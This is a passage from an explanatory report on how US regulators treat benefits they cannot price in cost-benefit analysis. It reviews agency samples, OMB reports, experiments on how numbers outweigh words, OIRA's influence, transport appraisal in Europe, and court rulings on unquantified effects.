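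Some agencies did much better than others. EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation issued 35 of the 50 rules that had at least some figures for both costs and benefits. The Department of Agriculture issued four rules and put a dollar value on the benefits of none of them. One required country-of-origin labels on food, though researchers had already studied what American shoppers would pay for such labels.

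For 77 of the 106 rules, agencies said they lacked data or a suitable model. They said in only nine that an effect couldn't be quantified in principle, and in six of those they cited values such as fairness and human dignity. Masur and Posner accept that dignity may be hard to price, but point out that agencies also expected ordinary economic benefits from all six rules and didn't price those either. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission widened the legal definition of disability in 2011, a member of the public sent it research valuing workplace adjustments at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker, but the commission didn't use the figures.

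Other gaps looked easy to fill. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security let some immigrants stay in the United States with their American relatives while they waited for a decision, where previously they had to wait abroad. It said it couldn't put a value on keeping families together because it didn't know how long the wait abroad usually was. Masur and Posner found it implausible that the department kept no such statistics, and suggested that it could have gotten the number from a short survey anyway.

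Neither Masur and Posner's sample nor Sinden's could include rules that agencies considered and dropped, even those dropped because their priced benefits looked too small. A former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Masur and Posner that people used to think the commission "stacked the deck" against regulation by refusing to quantify benefits other than effects on health. They couldn't verify this. But counting an unquantified effect as zero would do the most damage when it led an agency to abandon a rule, so both samples probably miss the worst cases.

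### Earlier counts, and Europe

Sinden also cites several older studies. One, published in 2000 by the economist Robert Hahn, who often criticised the quality of agencies' analyses, and his colleagues, covered 48 analyses of environmental, health and safety rules. In 28 per cent of those analyses, the agency had priced every benefit it mentioned. Hahn and his colleagues didn't try to judge how large the unpriced benefits were.

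A 2007 paper by Hahn and Patrick Dudley found that EPA had put a dollar value on at least some benefits in half of 74 analyses from 1982 to 1999. In Sinden's later sample, it did so in 42 of 45. The samples may differ in other ways, but EPA seems to have become much more likely to value some benefits in dollars, though it is still far from valuing all of them.

In 2006 Andrea Renda studied the first 70 impact assessments by the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws. The Commission priced some benefits in only 28 per cent of them and quantified all or nearly all of the benefits in 14 per cent. Renda's 28 per cent is a much worse result than Hahn's figure, because Hahn counted only analyses that priced every stated benefit. The Commission's system was then in its first years, so Renda's figures are a poor guide to what it does now.

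### The budget office's reports to Congress

Congress requires OMB to report every year on the costs and benefits of major rules, both in total and by agency (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations*, 2025). The most recent report, published in January 2025, covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2023.

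OMB (2025) covers 30 major rules, excluding those that mainly move federal money around, such as changes to Medicare payments. Agencies gave figures for both costs and benefits for 19 rules, for costs but not benefits for ten, and for benefits but not costs for one. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 36.7 per cent of the 30 rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". Each of those 11 rules had a figure for one side, although the wording suggests they had none.

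The 36.7 per cent is a minimum for how often something was missing, because an agency can give a benefit figure that covers only some of the benefits. It is lower than the 53 per cent of rules in Masur and Posner's sample that lacked figures on at least one side. But their sample included rules on federal health programs, so we can't tell from the two percentages whether agencies have improved.

For fiscal 2023, OMB reported total annual benefits of $30.7 billion to $49.0 billion and total annual costs of $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion, in 2001 dollars, for the 19 rules with both figures. Neither total includes the ten rules without benefit figures. In *Goodbye to the roaring twenties of regulation?*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, put the cost of the ten rules at $1.92 billion a year, compared with $16.1 billion for the 19. That is about $190 million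 per rule against $850 million, so the rules without benefit figures were again cheaper on average.

OMB's method avoids comparing a rule's full cost with a benefit of zero, but for the 19 rules, any benefit that an agency did not put a dollar value on still counts as zero. Sinden criticises an earlier report, from 2014, for stating that regulation in Obama's first term had produced net benefits of $200 billion a year and acknowledging only several pages later that the estimates were incomplete. She sees these yearly totals as false formality.

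Some researchers have themselves counted unpriced benefits as zero. Hahn compiled data on 136 rules and gave dozens of them a benefit of zero because the agencies hadn't priced any. One was a 1995 EPA rule on waste incinerators. EPA had prices for particles, acid gases and nitrogen oxides but not for dioxin, cadmium, mercury or lead. Hahn argued that any other number would be arbitrary, and that a zero encourages agencies to produce better figures. Masur and Posner reply that the incentive is pointless when the information is unobtainable or too expensive. Zero was also too low for the four toxic substances, since scientists knew all four were dangerous.

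OMB doesn't seem to have published a later report. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ten Thousand Commandments* (2025) noted that the one for fiscal 2024 had not come out, and *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) called for OMB to restore the report. OMB has published a tally for Trump's order to remove ten rules for each new one, *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. It reports that agencies took 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025 and saved $211.8 billion in present and future regulatory costs. That total covers only costs, so it doesn't show what benefits the public lost, whether or not they had been given a dollar value.

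### How large the missing effects might be

In a few cases, the size of an omitted effect can be roughly guessed. The two air toxics rules in which EPA priced some of the targeted harm both covered mercury from power stations. EPA counted only the IQ that children lose when their mothers eat contaminated, recreationally caught freshwater fish during pregnancy. A 2005 study by Glenn Rice and James Hammitt, which Sinden cites, estimated that cutting mercury would bring IQ benefits of $194 million to $288 million a year and cardiovascular benefits of $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year. If these estimates are right, the cardiovascular effect that EPA left out was about 17 times as large as the IQ effect it priced.

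Even a seventeenfold undercount may not change the result. For the second mercury rule, in 2011, EPA estimated about $5 million in mercury benefits against $9.6 billion in costs. Seventeen times $5 million is $85 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost. EPA also left out fish that people buy, a large part of their exposure to mercury, so the true figure could have been much higher. But the rule easily passed a cost-benefit test only because EPA estimated its total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from cutting particle pollution.

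Sometimes an agency did part of the calculation and stopped. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department tightened safety rules for deepwater drilling. It put the chance of a catastrophic spill at 1 in 4,123 for each new well, because one such spill had occurred in 4,123 wells. It didn't estimate how much the new measures would reduce that chance or what a spill would cost. Masur and Posner note that the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion by February 2013, more than two years after the rule. Dividing that by 4,123 gives an expected loss of about $10 million per well, so halving the risk would be worth about $5 million per well. A single spill is weak evidence for a probability, and Masur and Posner criticise the department for ignoring how long each well had operated. Still, officials could have compared even a crude estimate like this with the cost of the measures.

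## Whether decision-makers neglect what has no number

A missing number can change a decision only if officials rely on the numbers that remain. Critics of cost-benefit analysis assume they do, so that kidney damage described in words counts for less than a compliance cost given in dollars. In experiments, ordinary people do give less weight to information in words than to the same information in numbers, though they don't ignore the words. Government decisions fit the critics' claim less well. Agencies often issue rules whose quantified costs exceed their quantified benefits, and OIRA has pressed agencies to weaken rules with quantified net benefits.

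### The same facts in numbers and in words

Tribe argued in 1971 that numbers crowd out whatever can't be counted, but he had no experiments to support this. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The researchers registered each design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. In 20 of the experiments, people favored the option that was better on the attribute shown in numbers. The other experiment tested a possible explanation.

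In one experiment, 2,000 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. Employee A had a 95 per cent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the firm. Employee B had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. Each participant saw one of four versions, chosen at random. Where a version used words, 95 per cent became "almost certain", 90 per cent "highly likely", 80 per cent "very good chance" and 70 per cent "likely". The researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for, so everybody had the same information.

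| What participants saw in numbers | Share who promoted A |
|---|---|
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Participants made similar choices whether everything was in numbers or everything was in words, and the difference (27.9 versus 32.7 per cent) could be due to chance. But they were 22.4 percentage points more likely to promote A when only A's strength was given in numbers than when only B's was.

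Participants gave the attribute described in words less weight than they would have given a number, but far more than zero. Among those who saw numbers only for advancement, 56 per cent promoted B, although A wins on advancement by 95 to 80. Their only reason to choose B was the phrase "highly likely". If they had given the words no weight, all of them would have promoted A.

Choices shifted in the same direction in the other seven main experiments. Each row below shows how often people chose one option when its stronger attribute was given in numbers, and how often they chose it when its weaker attribute was.

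| Choice | Participants | Stronger attribute in numbers | Weaker attribute in numbers | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (price or rating) | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern (calculus or management grade) | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site (transport links or sustainability) | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Worker to hire, for real pay | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
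| Charity, real donation, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Park to fund (benefit or efficiency) | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Charity, real donation, national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The conference choice is the closest to what a regulator faces. Participants read that a committee had scored two sites from 1 to 5 for how well connected and how sustainable they were. Each score had a verbal label, such as "moderate" for a 3 in sustainability and "excellent" for a 5, and participants could look at the key while they decided. Even so, replacing a number with its label moved the result by 17 points.

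In the hiring experiment, the bias cost participants a small amount of money. They picked another Prolific worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores in a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 26 cents on average, compared with 28 cents for those who saw the maths score as a number.

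Officials often consider a single draft rule with no alternative to compare it with. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* include a version of the hotel experiment that resembles this situation, in which 1,000 people each saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. For the expensive, highly rated hotel, 72.4 per cent would book when the rating was in numbers, compared with 40.2 per cent when the price was in numbers. For the cheap hotel, this choice of format made little difference. So putting something in numbers can affect a yes-or-no decision too, at least when a high price is the reason to say no.

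### Why the numbers weigh more

Chang and colleagues think the main cause is that numbers are easier to compare. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but to compare "almost certain" with "very good chance", most people would first have to turn the phrases back into percentages.

Chang and colleagues tested this with a choice between two parks, one that would benefit the community more and one that was the more efficient project. Some participants saw scores that were easy to read, 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same fractions as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy numbers, people were 9.1 percentage points more likely to choose the more beneficial park when benefit was the attribute given in numbers. With the awkward numbers, they were 5.7 points less likely to. On these figures the effect reversed, though Chang and colleagues describe it as weakened. A repeat with different scores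 also found that awkward numbers weakened the effect.

The same explanation predicts that people who are more comfortable with numbers will be more affected, and they were. In the national sample, participants rated their comfort with numbers on a six-point scale and took a short test of their numerical skill. Each extra point of comfort added about 10 percentage points to the shift, but skill made no detectable difference.

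Other explanations did worse. Putting an attribute in numbers didn't seem to signal that somebody thought it important. Participants choosing between restaurants called cost the more important factor about as often when cost was in numbers (72.4 per cent) as when travel time was (76.4 per cent). They remembered attributes in numbers only slightly better than other attributes, 93.3 per cent of the time against 91.7. The effect remained when participants had to wait ten seconds before answering. In another experiment, 77.6 per cent of participants correctly saw that a difference shown in numbers and one shown in bars were the same size, and drawing their attention to the sizes didn't remove the effect either.

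The effect also held when the numbers were ranges, such as a price of $25 to $45. EPA usually reports its priced benefits as a range and warns about the uncertainty. That warning may help readers judge the priced benefits, but these results suggest it will do little to make them give more weight to a harm described only in words.

### Whether officials would do the same

None of the experiments tested officials. Most participants were members of the public who earned 32 cents for a two-minute survey. The in-person donors came from two university laboratories and a research storefront in Chicago. The researchers also advertised a vote on a $1,000 donation through Facebook and Instagram, but attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people they wanted. The 12.7-point shift in that vote was not statistically significant at the usual level. The basic effect is unlikely to be a fluke because it was repeated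 many times, though all the repetitions come from one team.

Officials might resist the effect better because they spend weeks on a rule, can ask their staff what a phrase means, and hear from people who will complain if they overlook something. But they may also be more prone to it, since the effect was stronger in people more comfortable with numbers, and OIRA has traditionally hired people trained in economics, policy analysis, statistics and law.

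The experiments also leave out the hardest feature of a real unquantified effect, which is that its size is unknown. Participants who read "likely" knew that it meant 70 per cent, so any difference in their choices came from the format. An official who reads that a rule will bring "substantial" ecological benefits doesn't know what amount the word stands for, and often the agency can't say. If the official gives the benefit less weight, that might be a bias, or it might be a sensible response to not knowing how large the benefit is. The experiments can't show which, because they were designed to remove that uncertainty.

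Chang and colleagues also raise the possibility that people may resist numbers where putting a figure on something feels distasteful, as in moral choices. Rules that prevent deaths or protect disabled people involve such choices. The researchers leave to later work whether people underweight information merely because it is hard to compare, which is the question that matters most to critics of regulatory analysis.

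The format of a regulatory analysis resembles the experiments when an agency is choosing between versions of a rule. Each version has a cost in dollars and, for example, an effect on wildlife described in words. If officials behave like the participants, they will tend to favor the cheaper versions.

### Rules issued in spite of the sum

Masur and Posner found 36 rules issued in four years with a price for their costs and none for their benefits. Officials would almost never issue such rules if they simply followed the total of priced effects. EPA also went ahead with all 15 rules in Sinden's sample whose priced benefits fell short, or may have fallen short, of their costs.

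Many of these decisions have a legal explanation, since Congress often tells agencies to decide on other grounds. When EPA regulated lead in drinking water in 1991, it estimated that replacing lead service pipes would cost more than the benefits it could quantify. It still required replacement wherever cheaper corrosion treatment had failed, because the Safe Drinking Water Act directed EPA to get as close to zero lead as was feasible.

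Regulators can even act to protect something with no agreed dollar value. In the same year, EPA required the Navajo Generating Station, a coal-fired power station whose smoke spoiled the view at the Grand Canyon, to cut the pollution responsible by 90 per cent. EPA had tried to put a dollar value on a clearer view, but nobody could agree on it. A cost estimate moved the negotiations instead. Engineers found that a 90 per cent cut averaged over a year would be cheaper than one the plant had to achieve every month, and the parties settled on the annual average. They never had to decide how much a clear view was worth, except in the loose sense that they accepted the cost of getting one.

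These cases rule out the strong version of the claim, that a negative or incomplete total always stops a rule. Evidence about rules that agencies weakened or dropped during development has to come from drafts.

### What OIRA asked agencies to change

Congress's auditors examined 85 health, safety and environmental rules that OIRA reviewed between June 2001 and July 2002, and judged that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006), the law professor Driesen used drafts, agency files, court decisions and interviews with officials to work out which way OIRA had pushed each of the 25.

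In 24 of them, every change OIRA suggested would have weakened or delayed protection. In the other, OIRA objected to a condition, unrelated to safety, for certifying foreign aircraft repair stations. It never asked for a stricter rule. Agencies didn't always accept its suggestions. EPA, for instance, kept its limits on motorcycle emissions as written after manufacturers supported part of its approach and dismissed OIRA's doubts about the safety of catalytic converters.

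Agencies had estimated that benefits exceeded costs for six of the 25 rules. An official who relied on those estimates would have approved the six rules or asked whether stricter versions would do better. OIRA opposed or tried to weaken all six. For three of them, it doesn't seem to have disputed that benefits exceeded costs.

One of the three covered snowmobiles. EPA proposed to cut their pollution by half, and calculated that the fuel saved would be worth more than twice the cost of compliance, before counting any gain to health or the environment. OIRA wanted more alternatives, a discussion of whether some models would disappear from the market, and figures for the environmental benefits. EPA couldn't reliably quantify effects on visibility and habitat. It adopted a 30 per cent cut in carbon monoxide instead, mainly out of concern that some models would disappear, and a federal appeals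 court later found that reasoning arbitrary. EPA eventually estimated the health benefits of the whole rule, which also covered other engines, at $8 billion and the costs at $210 million.

The rule in that case passed the cost-benefit test despite the missing figures, but the gaps gave OIRA a reason to say that EPA's work was unfinished. An agency short of time can answer that objection most easily by proposing a less strict rule. Missing figures can therefore hurt a rule whose benefits exceed its costs even without them, which critics who concentrate on the arithmetic tend to miss.

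For the other 19 rules, agencies hadn't put a dollar value on any benefits before the review. One of these rules covered large ships, which emitted more than 200,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form fine particles and ozone. EPA had no adequate emission inventories for individual ports, so it couldn't connect the ships to illness in particular places. It proposed limits that the industry already met, to be followed by limits 30 per cent lower. OIRA opposed the lower limits, and EPA dropped them.

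The rule that best fits the critics' account concerned runoff from building sites, which pollutes rivers and closes beaches. EPA's preferred version would have cost $2.46 billion, and its consultants' best estimate of the benefits was $3.2 billion to $5 billion. That estimate covered only savings such as less dredging and cheaper water storage and treatment. EPA had put no dollar value on open beaches, wildlife, or less exposure to bacteria. OIRA argued for a lower benefit figure and, as far as Driesen could tell, gave the unpriced benefits no weight. EPA abandoned the rule. But OIRA also objected that runoff is a local problem that states should handle, and it might have opposed the rule on that ground whatever the total benefits were.

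### How much the 25 rules can prove

Driesen makes a strong case that OIRA consistently pushed for weaker rules, but a much weaker case that it did so because numbers were missing. OIRA sought to weaken rules whether or not their benefits had monetary values, so missing values can't fully explain its behavior. Driesen studied only 25 rules. Testing whether a missing value made a rule more vulnerable would require comparing them with the 60 rules that OIRA left largely alone and counting how many in each group had monetized benefits.

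Some of OIRA's requests had nothing to do with costs and benefits. The Agriculture Department planned to compensate owners who destroyed deer and elk herds infected with a relative of mad cow disease, and OIRA suggested capping the payment at 95 per cent of an animal's value. Nobody had asked for a cost-benefit analysis. Twenty of the 25 rules were expected to cost less than $100 million a year, too little to require a full analysis. Driesen concedes that some of OIRA's review had little to do with the analysis, but he thinks cost-benefit analysis still gave OIRA's economists an ideological justification for reviewing rules according to their own policy preferences.

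The sample also comes from 14 months of one administration. George W. Bush had put John Graham, an enthusiastic advocate of cost-benefit analysis, in charge of OIRA. Driesen remarked that people who think the method is neutral might expect Graham's office to use it neutrally. A sceptic could answer that an office set up to restrain agencies will mostly ask for restraint, and that agencies keen on their missions may propose the strictest rule they can defend. On that view, OIRA could ask for a less strict rule every time and still sometimes be right.

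OIRA's influence also starts before it sees a draft. In 1996, Transportation Department officials told Congress's auditors that they didn't propose certain provisions because they knew OIRA would not accept them. Studies of drafts miss provisions that officials never wrote down, so they leave out an unknown share of OIRA's effect.

### Better analyses and better rules

*The triumph of regulatory politics* (Shapiro and Morrall, 2012) examined 109 major US rules issued between 2000 and 2009 and found little correlation between how much information a rule's analysis contained and the rule's net benefits. If officials learned from analysis, rules with fuller analyses should turn out better.

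Politics was a better predictor of net benefits. In *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro and Morrall sorted the rules by the number of public comments and by whether an agency had issued them in the last six months of an administration, when controversial rules tend to come out. Of the 25 rules that drew few comments and didn't come out late, 17 had net benefits above the median. Of the 44 that drew many comments or came out late, 30 were below it. Both men support cost-benefit analysis and used to work at OIRA, and they found the results disappointing.

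The study measures how good a rule is by the agency's own monetised total, which is a problem because rules that protect wildlife or civil rights tend to attract many comments and to have benefits without a price. Controversial rules could therefore show lower net benefits even if they were just as good. A fuller analysis might also uncover costs as easily as benefits, in which case there is no reason to expect higher totals where the analysis is fuller. The study is decent evidence that analysis did not steer agencies towards rules with high monetised net benefits, but it is poor evidence about whether the rules were wise.

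The one exception to the lack of a pattern was that rules with small positive net benefits, between zero and $100 million, had thinner analyses than rules with higher net benefits or with net costs. Shapiro and Morrall suspect that some agencies felt pressure to show a positive result and cut corners to get one. On that reading, officials care more about whether net benefits are positive than about how large they are, and would be tempted to stop analyzing once they had a positive total.

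Shapiro (2006) warned in *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis* that supporters and opponents of cost-benefit requirements both had little evidence for their claims about rulemaking. The 109 rules provide better evidence, but nobody in this debate has been able to observe the same agency deciding the same rule with and without the figures.

### Roads in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands

Transport comes closer to that ideal test. Road authorities calculate a benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) for many candidate projects, and governments can afford only some of them. Researchers can then check whether projects with high ratios are more likely to get funding.

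Eliasson, Börjesson, Odeck and Welde compared Norway and Sweden in *Does Benefit–Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (2015). In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which road projects were chosen. In Sweden, the benefit–cost ratio strongly influenced the projects that civil servants selected, but only weakly influenced those that politicians selected. Swedish planners also seemed to trim project costs, knowing that an analysis was coming, so the requirement to do one may have improved projects before selection.

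Interviews with politicians suggest the same. Karine Nyborg interviewed members of the Norwegian parliament for *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998). Many of them used the benefit–cost ratio to pick out projects to examine more closely, but did not rank projects by it alone. Niek Mouter interviewed Dutch politicians for *Dutch Politicians' Use of Cost–Benefit Analysis* (2017) and found that they often used an analysis as ammunition in debate.

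None of this suggests that politicians fixate on a number. They have another strong source of information because voters tell them which roads they want, and a new bypass is easy to picture without a benefit-cost ratio. A toxic chemical that few people have heard of has no such constituency, so the evidence from roads may understate how much a monetized total matters in decisions that get little public attention. Roads also differ from regulation in that their main benefit, travel time, has had a monetary value for decades.

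### The UK Treasury's worry about the ratio

In Britain the complaint has been the opposite, that officials give the benefit-cost ratio too much weight. After a review in 2020, the Treasury revised the Green Book, its guidance on appraising spending and policy, to put more weight on social value and help poorer areas get a fair share of investment, according to the University of Birmingham's *From Tick Box to Toolbox*. Five years later, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* recorded complaints that included, once again, an over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios, as well as weak explanations of what projects were for and confusion about how to appraise schemes meant to transform a place.

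The Treasury also observed that business cases typically address the best way to carry out a given project and seldom whether it is the right project for the area. By the time an analyst calculates a ratio, somebody has already decided what kind of thing to build. A benefit that nobody can price may have been left out of that decision or been the whole reason for it, and changing how people read the ratio won't correct a mistake made at that stage.

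The review found no conclusive evidence that the Green Book's method was biased towards particular regions. Its evidence on the ratio was what experts and officials said about practice, which is weaker than a comparison of ratios with decisions. Still, the people who complained had seen the process from inside, and the Treasury took them seriously enough to promise clearer guidance. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* described the problem as a "continued over-emphasis" on the ratio, which suggests that the Treasury didn't think the 2020 changes had fixed it.

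The Treasury has kept the benefit-cost ratio, which its 2025 review called valuable, according to Civil Service World's *‘Radically’ shorter Green Book will support place-based budgeting and transformational change*. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says the 2026 edition keeps the same analytical foundations but changes how officials apply them.

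The British complaint and the Scandinavian results are compatible if the ratio matters most to the officials who prepare and screen projects and least to the politicians who announce them. The Swedish figures show this split. An unpriced benefit would then be most likely to be neglected early on, when nobody outside the office is paying attention.

### When the number decides

A cost-benefit total influences decisions most clearly when officials are free to choose and the priced benefits are large enough to justify a rule without the unpriced ones. In 1985, EPA cut the amount of lead that small refiners could put in petrol. No statute set a deadline, and the analysis helped to persuade EPA to make the rule a priority. Lower repair and fuel bills alone were worth $1.1 billion, nearly twice the estimated cost, so the rule passed a cost-benefit test even with children's health counted as zero.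 Driesen accepts this as a case where cost-benefit analysis made a rule stricter. He found no other among the five cases usually cited, which come from a book edited by the former EPA economist Richard Morgenstern.

Driesen also describes a 2004 rule on diesel engines in off-road vehicles and machinery. EPA estimated annual benefits of about $80 billion, mostly from preventing early deaths, and costs of about $2 billion. OIRA supported the rule, but Driesen saw no sign that it asked for anything stricter, even with benefits forty times the costs. It seems that a large enough total could protect a rule from being weakened but would not lead anyone to strengthen it.

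There is some statistical evidence that figures also influence decisions. Maureen Cropper and colleagues studied EPA's decisions on 19 pesticides under a law that requires it to weigh costs against benefits. The estimated risks and benefits influenced which uses EPA cancelled, as did the participation of growers and environmental groups and who was running the agency.

In other cases, officials decide first and produce or ask for a number afterwards. Soon after Reagan took office, OIRA and a task force under Vice-President Bush pressed EPA to relax its existing limits on lead in petrol. They cited the new cost-benefit order but didn't base their case on any formal analysis, and EPA resisted. In a case like this, an official who already wants a weaker rule can use a missing estimate as an argument for it. Supplying the estimate would remove that argument but might not change the official's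 mind.

Governments have been most willing to skip cost-benefit analysis when removing rules. In the early 1980s OIRA argued at length with EPA about whether EPA had to analyze a possible tightening of the standard for particles, yet OIRA cleared the repeal of the standard for hydrocarbons in two days with no formal analysis. Stuart Shapiro, dean of the Bloustein School at Rutgers University, sees OIRA's October 2025 memo as a more open version of the same habit, since it directs agencies to ignore analysis in some important situations. He thinks cost-benefit analysis lost favor because, as economists got better at measuring the benefits of regulation, people began to see it as a tool that supported stricter rules.

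## How courts treat effects without a number

An agency that expects a lawsuit writes its analysis partly for a judge. If judges treat unquantified effects as zero, agencies have a reason to avoid rules whose benefits are hard to price, or to invent prices for those benefits.

Nobody can sue an agency simply for breaking Executive Order 12866, so judges instead apply the Administrative Procedure Act. It requires an agency to examine the relevant evidence and give reasons that connect it to the rule. Some statutes also require the agency to weigh costs, and judges then check that it did.

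Judges have rejected rules because an agency counted a real benefit as zero, and because an agency claimed a benefit it couldn't support. They have often accepted a description in words when the agency explained why it had no figure. But Masur and Posner say that courts rarely strike down a rule because its benefits have no price, so there are few rulings to draw conclusions from.

### Carbon dioxide from light trucks

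In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for pickups, sport utility vehicles and other light trucks. For the 2011 models, its analysts modeled adding fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's planned trucks until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. They put a value on the fuel saved and on effects such as crashes, noise and some air pollutants, but not on the cut in carbon dioxide, because published estimates varied so much. This omission pushed them towards a weaker standard.

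States and environmental groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with them about carbon in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). At the hearing, NHTSA's lawyer insisted that the agency had placed no value on carbon, rather than a value of zero. "We fail to see the difference," the judges wrote. The lawyer had also admitted that the estimates started at $3 per ton of carbon, so the judges concluded that the value was "certainly not zero".

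The judges didn't accept uncertainty as a reason for not valuing carbon emissions, because NHTSA had assigned dollar values to other uncertain effects, including energy security. For other parts of its analysis, the agency had also relied on a National Academy of Sciences committee that valued carbon at $50 per ton despite the wide range of estimates.

The omission also seemed large enough to matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that a price of $50 per ton would raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. NHTSA planned to raise the standard by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011. By NHTSA's conversion, the carbon values the challengers suggested came to 10 to 22 cents per gallon of fuel saved. The agency expected the 2011 trucks to save 2.8 billion gallons, so the missing benefit was $280 million to $616 million before discounting,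 compared with the $461 million in net benefits it had reported.

NHTSA also argued that if it counted carbon, it would have to count deaths from making trucks lighter, and that the two would cancel out. The judges found no evidence for this. They sent the rule back and told NHTSA to include a dollar value for carbon. Federal agencies later adopted a shared price, the social cost of carbon. The second Trump administration has told them to stop using it in most rules.

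In the truck case, the Ninth Circuit stated the critics' point that a blank is treated as a zero as plainly as any court has, but its reasoning depends on the challengers having good estimates. NHTSA had cited a 1992 ruling in which the same court let EPA ignore recycling as a way to reduce pollution from a waste incinerator in Spokane. The challengers in that case had no hard evidence that recycling would cut emissions from an incinerator that already had modern controls. Harms that scientists have barely studied, such as most of dioxin's effects on wildlife, are closer to the incinerator case.

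The ruling also doesn't settle whether a good description in words would have been enough, because NHTSA hadn't accounted for the carbon benefit in words either. But the judges ordered the agency to add a dollar value, which suggests that a description would not have satisfied them, at least for an agency that sets its standard by adding up monetary costs and benefits.

### Board elections, asbestos and financial crises

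The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has lost in court for the opposite reason. A 2010 SEC rule would have required companies to include candidates nominated by certain shareholders in the voting materials for board elections, according to Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Proxy Access Rule* (2011). Two business groups sued. They had a stronger basis for attacking the economic analysis because Congress requires the SEC to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation.

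The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, unanimously struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). As Hamilton (2011) explained, the SEC had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it estimated the benefits and rarely when it estimated the costs. Both estimates should have assumed the same number of contested elections. The judges also thought the SEC had too little evidence that the rule would improve boards and raise share prices.

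When the D.C. Circuit vacated the SEC's proxy access rule, one fault it listed, as quoted in Vorys' *D.C. Circuit Court Vacates Proxy Access Rule*, was that the agency had failed to quantify certain costs "or to explain why those costs could not be quantified". The court thus gave the SEC a choice between a figure and an explanation. The SEC didn't appeal. In 2012 its staff wrote new guidance on economic analysis, which is fairly direct evidence that agencies write their analyses with judges in mind.

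Courts also limit how far an agency can rely on an explanation in words. In 1989 EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. It estimated how many deaths the ban would prevent up to 2000 and treated deaths prevented after that as an unquantified benefit. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could sometimes decide a close case, but wouldn't let EPA use them to justify any cost, however high. EPA's reliance on words was especially weak here because it could have estimated the later deaths in the same way as the earlier ones.

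The D.C. Circuit was more lenient with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The commission had required more investment funds to register with it and report data, but hadn't estimated how much the data would help prevent financial crises. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the judges upheld the rule and wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Nobody had a credible estimate of that benefit, whereas the challengers in the truck case had several.

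### The fish that nobody priced

EPA's cooling-water rule for existing power stations was also challenged in court. EPA had dropped the strictest requirement after putting a monetary value on fewer than 2 per cent of the fish. Congress had told EPA to require the "best technology available" for limiting the damage, and the Second Circuit ruled in 2007 that EPA could not use cost-benefit analysis to choose that technology. The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009).

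Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the main opinion. According to Courthouse News, he noted that the Clean Water Act doesn't explicitly rule out cost-benefit analysis, and that EPA had been applying the provision case by case for nearly 30 years. He also noted that Riverkeeper, the environmental group that had sued, had conceded that industry shouldn't have to "spend billions to save one more fish or plankton". Agreeing to that means weighing money against fish, even without a price for the fish.

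Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with only part of the decision, argued that a complete ban on comparing costs and benefits would be hard to enforce because "every real choice requires a decision maker to weigh advantages against disadvantages" (quoted in POWER). EPA was also free not to use cost-benefit analysis, as Riverkeeper (2009) stressed after losing the case.

The Court had agreed to decide only whether EPA could compare costs and benefits at all. The quality of this comparison was a separate question, so the Court didn't approve EPA's treatment of the fish.

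Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his dissent that EPA had given zero value to the 98.2 per cent of fish and shellfish that people don't catch. The power stations killed an estimated 3.4 billion organisms a year. If EPA's percentage applies to that total, the agency priced about 61 million of them and left out more than 3.3 billion.

A majority of the justices allowed an agency's method without looking closely at what it had left out. In 2014, EPA issued a new rule for existing plants that left state and federal permit writers to decide plant by plant whether to require the cooling systems Riverkeeper wanted. Riverkeeper says these systems reduce fish kills by more than 95 per cent.

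### The mercury rule at the Supreme Court

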